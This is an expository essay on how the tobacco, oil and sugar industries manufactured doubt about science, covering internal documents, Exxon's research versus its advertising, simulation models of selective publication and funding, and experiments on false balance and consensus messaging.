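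Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote in a 1972 memo to its president that the industry had used a single strategy for nearly twenty years in the courts, in politics and with the public. He called it a "holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge without denying it. Panzer worried that it was becoming less effective, because sympathetic congressmen and heavy smokers needed something to believe in, and he recommended giving them "ready-made credible alternatives". One was the hypothesis that the kind of person who smokes is also the kind who gets cancer. Fisher had made this argument in the 1950s, and Cornfield and colleagues had answered it thirteen years before the memo.

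### Low-tar cigarettes

The companies also sold smokers a remedy for the harm they said was unproven. They brought in filters in the 1950s and heavily promoted low-tar brands in the 1970s. The tar figures in the advertisements came from machines that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, but people who switch to a weaker cigarette tend to take bigger puffs, smoke more cigarettes, or cover the tiny ventilation holes in the filter.

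The companies found this out early. In 1975 researchers at Philip Morris compared how people smoked ordinary Marlboros and Marlboro Lights, and found that the smokers took larger puffs on the Lights and got no less smoke from them. A year later Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that most people who had moved to filters were getting as much tar and nicotine as before, or more. Pepples noted that they had switched to reduce the risk to their health; some might otherwise have quit.

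Governments were working on the same idea. From 1968 until the late 1970s, company scientists served with government and university researchers on the Tobacco Working Group, part of a US National Cancer Institute programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette. The aim was reasonable, since tens of millions of people were going to keep smoking, but much of the work relied on readings from smoking machines. In 1978 Gio Gori, who ran the programme, and a colleague used such readings to estimate how many of the newest low-tar cigarettes a person could smoke each day without a detectable increase in risk. Shwed and Bearman blamed this safer-cigarette research for the split in the smoking literature in the 1970s.

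Britain went further in relying on the industry. Gilmore and colleagues report that the government took advice from a committee that included industry-nominated scientists, and that a later committee depended on the industry's research. Under a voluntary agreement in 1972, cigarette packs could carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". A planning document written for a large British tobacco company in 1989 shows that the companies knew such agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted the agreements to prevent binding rules and keep their access to ministers.

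None of this required denying that smoking causes cancer. A company can therefore give up at least part of the scientific argument and still protect its sales by steering people towards remedies that leave the product on the market.

### Exxon's research and the industry's campaign

Exxon's scientists briefed its senior management about global warming in July 1977. Over the next few years the company fitted out an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea, and its scientists built climate models with academic colleagues. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, 2017) quotes an internal study from 1979, which reported that, according to the most widely held theory, burning fossil fuels at the current trend would have "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The study also noted great uncertainty in the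 models. An Exxon briefing in 1982 put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.3 to 3.1 °C, but noted that there was not yet unambiguous evidence that the earth was warming.

These were fair summaries of the science at the time, and Exxon shared the science publicly. ExxonMobil lists more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists since 1983, some written with leading academics. In this respect, Exxon differs from Reynolds and Brown & Williamson. The charge against Exxon is that it said one thing in journals that few people read and another in newspapers. Supran and Oreskes stress that they are not accusing the company of suppressing research.

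Exxon's public approach changed as regulation came closer. In 1988 an internal memo on the greenhouse effect recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The next year oil, coal, car and electricity companies, mostly through their trade associations, founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers, including a Mobil scientist, drafted a primer on climate science. They wrote that the theories of the well-known contrarians offered no convincing arguments against the conventional model. The coalition cut that passage before circulating the primer. This is probably the closest parallel in the climate files to the tobacco documents, because an industry group removed a correct scientific judgement by its own experts that would have weakened its campaign.

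In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, assembled a team to plan a campaign about climate science. It included people from Exxon, Chevron and several think tanks, and a representative of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a group first set up with Philip Morris money to fight rules on second-hand smoke. The team planned to recruit five scientists with no long history in the climate debate and train them to talk to the press. They defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science and the media treated those uncertainties as conventional wisdom. Somebody leaked the plan to the *New York Times* that April. The document was a draft and does not show how much of the campaign went ahead, but ExxonMobil did fund groups of this kind. *Exxon's Snake Oil*, in Columbia Journalism Review, puts the company's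 spending through 2012 on think tanks and researchers who denied aspects of climate change at $30.9 million.

Exxon's early research became widely known only in 2015, when InsideClimate News published a series based on the company's internal documents. The *Los Angeles Times* and Columbia University's journalism school published their own investigation soon afterwards. ExxonMobil replied that the reporters had cherry-picked statements. It put a set of the documents online and invited people to "read all of these documents".

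### Counting what Exxon and Mobil said

Supran and Oreskes took up the invitation and collected 187 communications by Exxon, Mobil and the merged company, ExxonMobil. These included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* laid out like opinion pieces. One researcher read every document and recorded whether it supported or cast doubt on the view that global warming is real and human-caused. Both then independently coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall verdict for 89%.

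| Documents | Number taking a position | Share accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 26 of 36 | 12% |

Of the advertisements that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. In 1997, two years after the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

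The 80% for internal documents depends on a rule about dates. Supran and Oreskes decided that it was reasonable to doubt until 1990 that the world was warming, and until 1995 that humans were responsible, so they disregarded such doubts in earlier documents. The rule is meant to be fair to the company, but it also makes the internal documents look more confident than they were. Without it, only 17% of them simply accept human-caused warming, 61% combine acceptance with doubt and 22% only doubt. The contrast with the advertisements is then weaker, but about 78% of the internal documents still accept the science at least in part, compared with 19% of the advertisements.

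A critic could also say that the company had changed its mind, because nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990 and the advertisements start in 1989. But the company would then have moved towards doubt as the evidence grew stronger, which would need some explaining. The peer-reviewed papers are the better comparison because many appeared in the same years as the advertisements. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, ExxonMobil's scientists were helping to write IPCC reports that attributed recent warming to human activity while the company was paying for advertisements that called the science unsettled.

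### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, replied for the company in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). InsideClimate News reported the main objections in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. The company objected that Supran and Oreskes had treated Mobil's advertisements as evidence against Exxon, although the two were separate companies until 1999. It also objected that they had looked at only a tiny share of Mobil's advertisements, and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil, had chosen the sample. A reviewer whom ExxonMobil commissioned had also criticised the method.

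To test the complaint about sampling, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives and assembled 1,448 advertisements for a 2020 addendum. Most had nothing to do with climate change. Among the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt and 21% accepted the science. The original figures were 81% and 12%, so the first sample had exaggerated the contrast somewhat, but the conclusion held.

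The objection about Mobil is stronger. Before the merger, most of the research was Exxon's and most of the advertisements were Mobil's, so the conflict between them doesn't show that either company contradicted itself. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers this with an internal Mobil report from 1983. The report discussed warming of 3 to 6 °F from a doubling of carbon dioxide and included a warning that public concern could lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel". So Mobil also knew about the science before its advertisements attacked it. I think the more important answer is in the evidence from after the merger.

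In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertisement criticising a US government assessment for resting on "unreliable models". The merged company employed Exxon's climate scientists, so this example does not confuse Exxon with Mobil.

Both sides have interests to declare. ExxonMobil paid its reviewer, Kimberly Neuendorf, and used her review to defend itself against lawsuits. The review never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Supran and Oreskes received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the original study, and both have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies. InsideClimate News, which first published the files, has also received Rockefeller money. But the documents are public, and according to Supran and Oreskes, Swarup did not challenge their findings about any of the 187.

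### How accurate Exxon's projections were

Some of the documents contain graphs of projected temperatures, which anyone can now compare with actual temperatures. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found 16 projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academics.

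Supran and colleagues tested each projection in two ways. The simpler test compares the projected warming per decade with the measured warming. A model can pass this test by luck, if it overestimates future emissions and underestimates how strongly the climate responds to them. The other test corrects for this by asking how much warming the model produces for a given push from greenhouse gases. When carbon dioxide rises from a concentration *C₀* to *C₁*, the extra heating in watts per square metre is roughly

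*ΔF* = 5.35 × ln(*C₁*/*C₀*).

Doubling the carbon dioxide concentration adds 3.7 watts per square metre of radiative forcing. If temperature rises by *ΔT* while forcing rises by *ΔF*, the implied warming for a doubling is 3.7 × *ΔT*/*ΔF*. For example, a model that projects 0.5 °C of warming from 1 watt per square metre implies 1.85 °C for a doubling. A projection passed either test if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of error.

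| Test | Projections that passed | Graphs and tables that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given rise in greenhouse gases | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

This is where the published range of 63% to 83% comes from. Passing is easier for a projection with wide error bars, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, and those from its own models scored 72% to 75%, depending on the test. Eighteen academic and government projections averaged 69%. The average projected warming was also nearly the same, at 0.20 °C per decade for the company and 0.19 °C for the others.

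Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know that the projections would prove accurate. The scores show that the company knew about as much as academic scientists did, though not that it knew more. That is enough to rule out the defence that its own experts had reached a different view. In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". Exxon's scientists had been making them for more than twenty years. In documents from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, with a median answer of 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported detecting it in 1995.

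### From denying the science to attacking the solutions

ExxonMobil's advertisements gradually stopped disputing the science. Among those from 2005 onward, Supran and Oreskes found 15 that accepted human-caused warming, but 14 did so only by implication, typically by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. Thirteen of the 15 referred to the "risk" or "risks" of climate change or greenhouse gases, a word that implies a problem but not that it has begun. Their later paper, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), describes how the company also stressed consumers' "demand" for energy, which makes customers seem responsible for emissions.

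The wider campaign moved in the same direction. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues gathered 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. People sorted a sample of about 87,000 paragraphs by the claims they contained, and a model trained on that sample classified 4.6 million more. In the early years, the think tanks attacked climate science and climate policy about equally. After 2008, when Congress was preparing to limit emissions, they consistently attacked policy more than science. In the second quarter of 2009, more than 40% of their claims were that climate policies would do harm. The blogs continued to attack the science and scientists more than anything else.

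These are not company documents, so they cannot show that oil companies ordered the change. Coan and colleagues also looked at funding, but had usable figures for only 14 think tanks. Those that relied most on ten central conservative donors attacked the science more and the solutions less. The sample is too small to establish cause, and the pattern does not support the idea that donors were paying for the new emphasis.

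Members of Congress took up the new arguments without dropping the old ones. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026), Coan, Malla and colleagues classified claims in floor speeches from 1994 onwards. Over a third of the contrarian claims were about the cost of climate policy. Speeches were roughly five times more likely to contain attacks on climate solutions after 2021 than in the mid-2000s, but outright denial did not fall sharply. Members who received more money from fossil fuel companies made more contrarian claims, though party had a much larger effect.

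More recent company files also concern policy. In 2024, Democratic staff in Congress reported on documents obtained from the industry by subpoena. *Holding Big Oil Accountable for Climate Costs*, by Taxpayers for Common Sense, counts more than 4,500 that were previously undisclosed. According to Li's *Congressional report reveals how big oil engaged in disinformation* (2024), the staff accused the companies of lobbying against climate rules they supported in public. This was one party's reading of the files, but documents can establish a gap between lobbying and public statements.

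These arguments are harder to call manufactured doubt. Evidence can show that a company is wrong to dispute that smoking causes cancer, but whether a carbon tax costs too much depends partly on forecasts and partly on values, and honest economists disagree about it. Mainstream experts also make some of the claims that Coan and colleagues catalogued in 2021, such as the claim that carbon capture is unproven. An industry that has conceded the science can therefore keep a policy dispute open for a long time with arguments that nobody can simply refute.

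### What the files leave out

Internal documents are good evidence of intent and method but poor evidence of effect. Panzer thought that the holding strategy had worked brilliantly, but he was a lobbyist reporting to the head of a lobbying group and had reason to think so. No memo can show how many years the cigarette companies gained, because that depends on when people would have stopped smoking and legislators would have acted without the campaign.

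The files also contain very little of what ExxonMobil's managers told one another while they approved the company's advertisements. Only four of the 20 internal Exxon documents that take a position on climate change date from 1989 to 2004, when the advertisements expressed the most doubt about it. The documents that Congress examined start in November 2015. The tobacco files are far more complete, but the lawyers who shipped away the "deadwood" influenced which documents survived.

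Large archives create the opposite difficulty, since anyone who searches millions of pages will find something damning. Software makes searching easier without making the results easier to interpret. *INDRA* (2026) presents a tool for exploring industry archives and reports that about 1,800 fossil fuel company magazines never contain the phrase "climate science". The missing phrase proves little by itself, because a writer in 1985 would more likely have written "greenhouse effect".

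The most serious limit is that researchers can study only the companies whose papers they can get. Someone usually has to force the files open, but the sugar industry is a rare exception. In 2010 Cristin Kearns found 319 of the industry's documents through a Google search. They were among the papers that a chemistry professor who had advised the industry left to the University of Illinois. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt used them in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (2015) to show that by 1950 the industry's research foundation accepted that sugar damages teeth. The foundation looked for ways to control decay "other than restricting carbohydrate intake" rather than denying the finding, and helped pay for work on a vaccine and on enzymes that would break up plaque. In 1969 it sent its research priorities to the US government's dental institute, which used 78% of the submission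 in its own call for research. Kearns and colleagues caution that they relied on a single collection and could not interview the people involved.

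## Models of selective funding and selective publicity

Company files show what the executives were trying to do, but not whether it could work. The cigarette companies also advertised, lobbied and gave money to politicians, and many doctors and legislators smoked, so historians can't easily tell how much the selective use of science achieved by itself. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to isolate its effect with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simplified people gather evidence, talk to one another and revise their beliefs by fixed rules. The programmer can add a company and see what changes.

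### A propagandist who tells the truth

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists choosing between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. The scientists know that the old option works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who currently favour the new option test it a fixed number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are in touch with. The others stay with the old option and produce no new evidence.

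Policy makers don't run tests. They start out sceptical of the new option, hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the same rule as the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policy makers only those in which the new option succeeded less than half the time. Every result is genuine, and the propagandist has no influence over the scientists.

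Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the new option succeeds with probability 0.6, and the rival hypothesis is 0.4. A success is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the rival one, so each success multiplies the odds on the truth by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. After a study with *s* successes in *n* trials,

*new odds* = *old odds* × 1.5²ˢ⁻ⁿ.

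Suppose a policy maker starts at even odds and reads three independent studies, each with six successes in ten trials. Each study multiplies the odds by 1.5² = 2.25, so the three together bring them to about 11 to 1 for the truth. A company then supplies five more studies of the same size, each with four successes. Each of these divides the odds by 2.25, leaving them at about 5 to 1 against the truth.

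Such studies are easy to find. Even when the true rate is 0.6, a ten-trial study has about a 17% chance of producing four successes or fewer, so about thirty studies should yield five of them. The company could pay for thirty studies and publish those five, or pick them from thirty that other people had done. Nobody has to falsify a result or run a bad experiment. Yet all thirty together would typically contain about 180 successes in 300 trials, which favours the true rate by more than 30 billion to 1.

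The policy maker doesn't know how many studies the company chose from. If the true rate were 0.4, about nineteen of the thirty studies should have had four successes or fewer. Anyone who knew that the company had found only five such studies among the thirty would count this as evidence *for* the new option. This seems to me the best argument for making sponsors register every study in advance and publish all of them. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure in Scientific Research Networks* (David 2012) describes a model in which a research community's ability to settle a question depends critically on whether the scientists themselves disclose what they find.

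Larger studies also make it harder for the company to collect misleading results. With 100 trials per study, a success rate of 40% or lower turns up less than once in 10,000 studies. The company could use weaker results, since 49 successes in 100 trials shift the odds exactly as far as 4 successes in 10. But only about one study in sixty would have 49 or fewer successes, so the company would need roughly 300 studies, with 30,000 trials in total, to collect five of them. By then, three honest studies of the same size would have put the odds at tens of billions to 1.

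### When the propagandist wins

Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulation up to 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists found the truth. In those runs, the policy makers came to agree with the scientists after a short delay if there was no propagandist, but often became nearly certain of the opposite if there was one.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. Suppose 20 scientists each run a ten-trial study every round. About three of the studies will point the wrong way, and the propagandist who passes them on typically divides a policy maker's odds on the truth by about 45. Each scientist whom the policy maker follows directly multiplies those odds by 2.25. Following four scientists multiplies them by 26, which is too little to offset the propagandist, while following five multiplies them by 58, which is enough.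 In this example, the policy maker sometimes counts the same misleading result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the simulation without double counting and found the same pattern, with a weaker propagandist.

A bigger scientific community therefore does not protect a policy maker who still follows only five people, because the extra scientists produce more misleading results by chance, which the propagandist can pass on. A long debate can also be harmful. In earlier simulations, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists who communicate less are more likely to reach the truth, because they don't all abandon a good idea after one run of bad luck. But they also take longer to agree. If the propagandist is influencing the policy maker more than the scientists are, the delay gives the propagandist more time to mislead the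 policy maker.

A company that funds its own research does best to split it into the smallest studies it can get away with. At the extreme, it would split 1,000 trials into 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 400 or so failures, so that the new option never seemed to work. A single study of all 1,000 trials would almost certainly show more successes than failures, leaving the company with nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that publicising other people's results is often better for the company because it costs less and readers can't dismiss the work as industry science.

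Journalists can do some of the same damage without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to present controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw all the results or a random pair, and the balanced reporting never made them more accurate.

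The remedies are to consult more scientists and to fund a few large studies instead of many small ones. Weatherall and colleagues would also give scientists more credit for strong studies that find nothing, and suggest that researchers with small studies combine them before publishing. None of the simulated studies is badly designed, however. A real large study can have a design flaw throughout, which several smaller studies by different people might expose.

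The most questionable assumption is that the policy makers never wonder why everything they receive from the propagandist points the same way. Real officials usually recognize a lobbyist, but they may not if the lobbyist is a scientist with good credentials. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone cannot establish what happened with tobacco, but argue that it strengthens the historical case by showing that the propagandist's method can work on its own.

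I think the model strengthens the case less for lung cancer than for other harms. A propagandist has the least influence when the effect is large and the studies are big, and smoking's link with lung cancer was so strong that the companies had few contrary results to publicize. They relied more on research into other causes of cancer, which the model leaves out. The model fits heart disease better, because smoking raises that risk by a much smaller factor.

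### A company that never changes its mind

The propagandist in that model reports real results, whereas *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) considers a company whose results are always slightly too good. Its example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954 more than 2,000 women had taken part in four randomised trials, none of which showed that it worked. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. Many of them consulted a free drug guide whose entries came from the manufacturers. The guide recommended DES for threatened miscarriage until 1969, without mentioning the contrary evidence.

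In the simulation, doctors prescribe whichever of two drugs they think is better and share their results. A company promotes the slightly worse drug and inflates its reported success rate by a few percentage points, regardless of what anyone else finds. The doctors never settle on the better drug. Once they have all switched to it, the company is the only source of data on the worse drug, and its figures eventually lead a doctor to switch back. That doctor's honest data on the worse drug then counteracts the company's figures until everyone has returned to the better one.

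Close contact among the doctors helps, although Zollman found the opposite for honest communities. In one set of simulations, six doctors in a loose network used the better drug 42% of the time in the long run. When all six shared results with one another, they used it 63% of the time, because each doctor's honest data on the company's drug reached everyone.

Holman and Bruner then let the doctors decide whom to trust. Each doctor gives less weight to sources whose results are repeatedly surprising, given what the doctor already believes. When the company's bias was larger than before, doctors who had to trust everyone almost never prescribed the better drug, while doctors who could choose whom to trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Large biases were easier to detect than small ones, so a company has good reason to keep its bias small.

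This result supports discounting sources with a known bias. The British advisory agency NICE once considered giving industry-funded studies less weight, but decided against it. The rule in the simulation has a serious weakness, though, because it also reduces the influence of honest researchers with surprising results. A minority of the simulated doctors kept listening to the company because it had already influenced their expectations, so its figures looked normal to them. In 1950 a doctor who followed this rule might well have discounted Doll and Hill. Discounting studies according to who paid for them avoids this problem, but only if readers can find out who paid.

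### Funding honest scientists

Even complete information about payments would not solve the whole problem, because a company can bias a field by choosing which honest researchers to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Their main case is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster kind of study, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs. Morganroth had already favoured this approach before taking industry money. When Winkle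 identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner's simulation has 20 researchers, each with a method that makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. Occasionally one leaves, and the replacement adopts the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. A company funds anyone whose method makes its inferior product look good enough. The money pays for more trials, so these researchers influence more colleagues and train more successors. Nobody changes a method or a belief because of the money, yet the more the company spends, the less likely the field is to settle on the truth. Selective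 funding has this effect only if the researchers start with different methods.

A contributor to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* values idealised models mainly as counterexamples to policy claims that sound obvious, such as the claim that industry funding corrupts science by corrupting researchers. For this purpose, the simulation doesn't need to be realistic. It shows that rules about individual integrity and conflicts of interest aren't enough, because a field could follow them all and still become biased.

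Independent funding, the natural remedy, can make things worse. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers, the field did worse, because company money had made the researchers the company favoured more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers often fail to disclose their funding properly. They also object that the simulated company knows in advance how each scientist's method will perform. A real company can make a fair guess from published papers, as the drug companies evidently did. To test the objection, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto built a version with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn from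 experience whom to fund. The company still disrupted the consensus, most easily when the scientists' methods varied a lot.

In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's model, a second funder that chose scientists at random partly counteracted the company. They therefore suggest looking into lotteries for research grants, usually among proposals that have already passed a quality check. The evidence for this is thin so far. Their random funder could support any number of scientists, which few public agencies can do, and they did not simulate a merit-based funder for comparison.

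Another approach is to give companies fewer methods to choose from. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that drug approval rules already limit industry's influence in this way. But a regulator can choose the wrong method. The FDA approved the heart drugs, and only a trial that counted deaths exposed the mistake.

The same reasoning may apply outside medicine. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) includes industrial selection among the ways technology companies, including AI companies, can influence research on their products.

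### A stubborn minority

*Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) simulates the climate dispute using real temperatures from 1950 to 2017. Its 1,000 simulated scientists all start out 1% confident that the climate is changing. Each year they calculate the recent warming trend, typically over 15 years, and then receive five reports of trends from others. A trend of *β* °C a year multiplies their odds by 10 to the power *β*, so 0.02 °C a year multiplies them by about 1.05.

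Some simulations include contrarians, who look at only three years of data and subtract 0.015 from every trend before interpreting it. For them, a trend of 0.02 °C a year multiplies the odds by only 1.01. Without the subtraction, even agents who looked at three years at a time eventually accepted that the climate was changing, because the brief cooling spells did not outweigh the warming. So cherry-picking short periods was not enough to sustain denial in the simulation without a bias in how the contrarians read the evidence.

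Without contrarians, the simulated scientists were practically certain by about 2000. Contrarians had almost no effect when they made up 3% of the community and of its discussions, which is roughly their real share among climate scientists. Having more contrarians, or giving them a larger part in the discussion, delayed agreement among the scientists but never prevented it. Lewandowsky and colleagues call this effect "seepage".

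The public was easier to influence, because its 1,000 simulated members never saw the temperatures and heard only other people's interpretations. They still came to share the scientists' view when contrarians made up 20% of both the community and the voices they heard. They remained unconvinced only when contrarians received more attention than their numbers warranted, perhaps as much as the scientists did. Lewandowsky and colleagues propose that the media stop amplifying the minority.

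The timing of these results deserves little weight. If each update multiplies an agent's odds by 1.05, the agent needs about 100 updates to get from 1% confidence to even odds, which takes roughly 17 years at six updates a year. A different formula for turning trends into odds would give a different date. The agents also treat overlapping trends as new evidence, although this year's 15-year trend shares 14 years of data with last year's. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that real Americans accepted climate change about as widely twenty years before their simulated public did. Their model leaves out political attitudes and the credibility of sources, both of which affect what people believe about the climate.

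Their remedy also depends on knowing how large the minority is. For climate, editors can look up paper counts and surveys of scientists. Before scientific closure, nobody can say with much confidence what share of coverage a dissenting group should get.

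## Experiments on what creates doubt and what removes it

Psychologists have run experiments on real people, who have the political loyalties that the simulated public lacked. They randomly choose who reads a message that raises doubt, or one meant to remove it, then compare the groups' answers. They often report the difference as an effect size called *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

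### Two opposed experts

Critics of the press call it false balance when a journalist gives equal space to two opposing experts even though nearly all other experts agree with one of them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether adding the number of experts on each side corrects the problem.

In the first three studies, of roughly 180 to 280 people each, everyone saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a good, mixed or bad review. Some also read an excerpt from each film's most favourable review and one from its least favourable, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics. The effect sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, with the largest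 in the study where people rated each excerpt before estimating the score.

Koehler then gave 393 people the results of a real poll of economists. On one question, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. On questions with this kind of consensus, people who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. False balance had this effect even though the exact percentages were on the same screen. The comments made little difference on questions that really did divide the economists.

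Koehler measured people's estimates of expert opinion rather than their own opinions, and chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings. In three later experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read the mainstream view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. A statement emphasising the broader consensus then reduced the weight people gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*.

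John Cook, who led the count of climate abstracts, and two colleagues ran a similar test on 714 Americans (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*). People who read a falsely balanced article put agreement among climate scientists at 63.5% on average, against 68.9% for people who read nothing, an effect size of about 0.24. The article had no clear effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policy. People who learned of the 97% consensus before reading the article put agreement at 86.1%.

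This result is consistent with Koehler's because the two studies make different comparisons. Cook and colleagues show that the number more than offsets the effect of the article, while Koehler shows that opposed comments still weaken the effect of the number. A journalist who reports both the number and the disagreement informs readers better than one who reports only the disagreement, but worse than one who reports only the number.

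Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. A warning about false balance before the debate reduced the harm that the vaccine's opponent did to people's attitudes. Inviting five defenders of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each, did not reduce it. The participants were highly educated, many of them students, so the warning may work less well on other audiences.

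Estimates of how common false balance is depend on who is counted. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists. In 30 mainstream outlets, the contrarians appeared in 2,482 articles and the scientists in 2,463. But the contrarians included politicians and business people, whom reporters quote for reasons other than balance. Among people who had published research, the scientists appeared in 38% more of these articles than the contrarians did.

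### Telling people how many scientists agree

Most people underestimate the agreement among climate scientists, so many campaigners tell them how high it is. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international test of this approach, with 10,527 participants. Before reading anything, participants underestimated the 97% consensus by 12 percentage points on average. About a third then read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third, the comparison group, read an unrelated message. The last column of the table shows each effect as the share of the comparison group that the average reader of the consensus message would outscore, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

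| Outcome | Effect size | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The result in the first row is the least impressive, because people who have just read "97%" may give a number close to it only because they remember the message. The effects on belief are small but probably real, and the evidence slightly favors no effect on support for action. Većkalov and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that found much the same pattern. The remaining third of the participants also read that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this didn't make them more worried or more supportive of action.

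The participants were volunteers recruited online, and 68% had a university degree. They may have had less to learn from the message than the general public.

### Persuasion or political identity

The main theory behind these messages is the "gateway belief" model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested on Americans in 2015. They proposed that learning about the consensus makes people more certain that humans are changing the climate and more worried about it, and that this in turn makes them support action.

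The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks that Americans' opinions on climate change mostly express loyalty to a political or cultural group. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalysed the 2015 data and objected that people who read the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Kahan also cited a study by Bolsen and Druckman, which had found no effect on support for climate policy and a backfire among politically sophisticated Republicans, and a partial replication by Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma, in which consensus messages failed to change beliefs.

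Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the message had shifted some key beliefs, and that their model predicted only an indirect effect on support. In 2019 they published a replication with 6,301 Americans. This time the message also raised support for action directly, and conservatives changed their beliefs more than liberals did.

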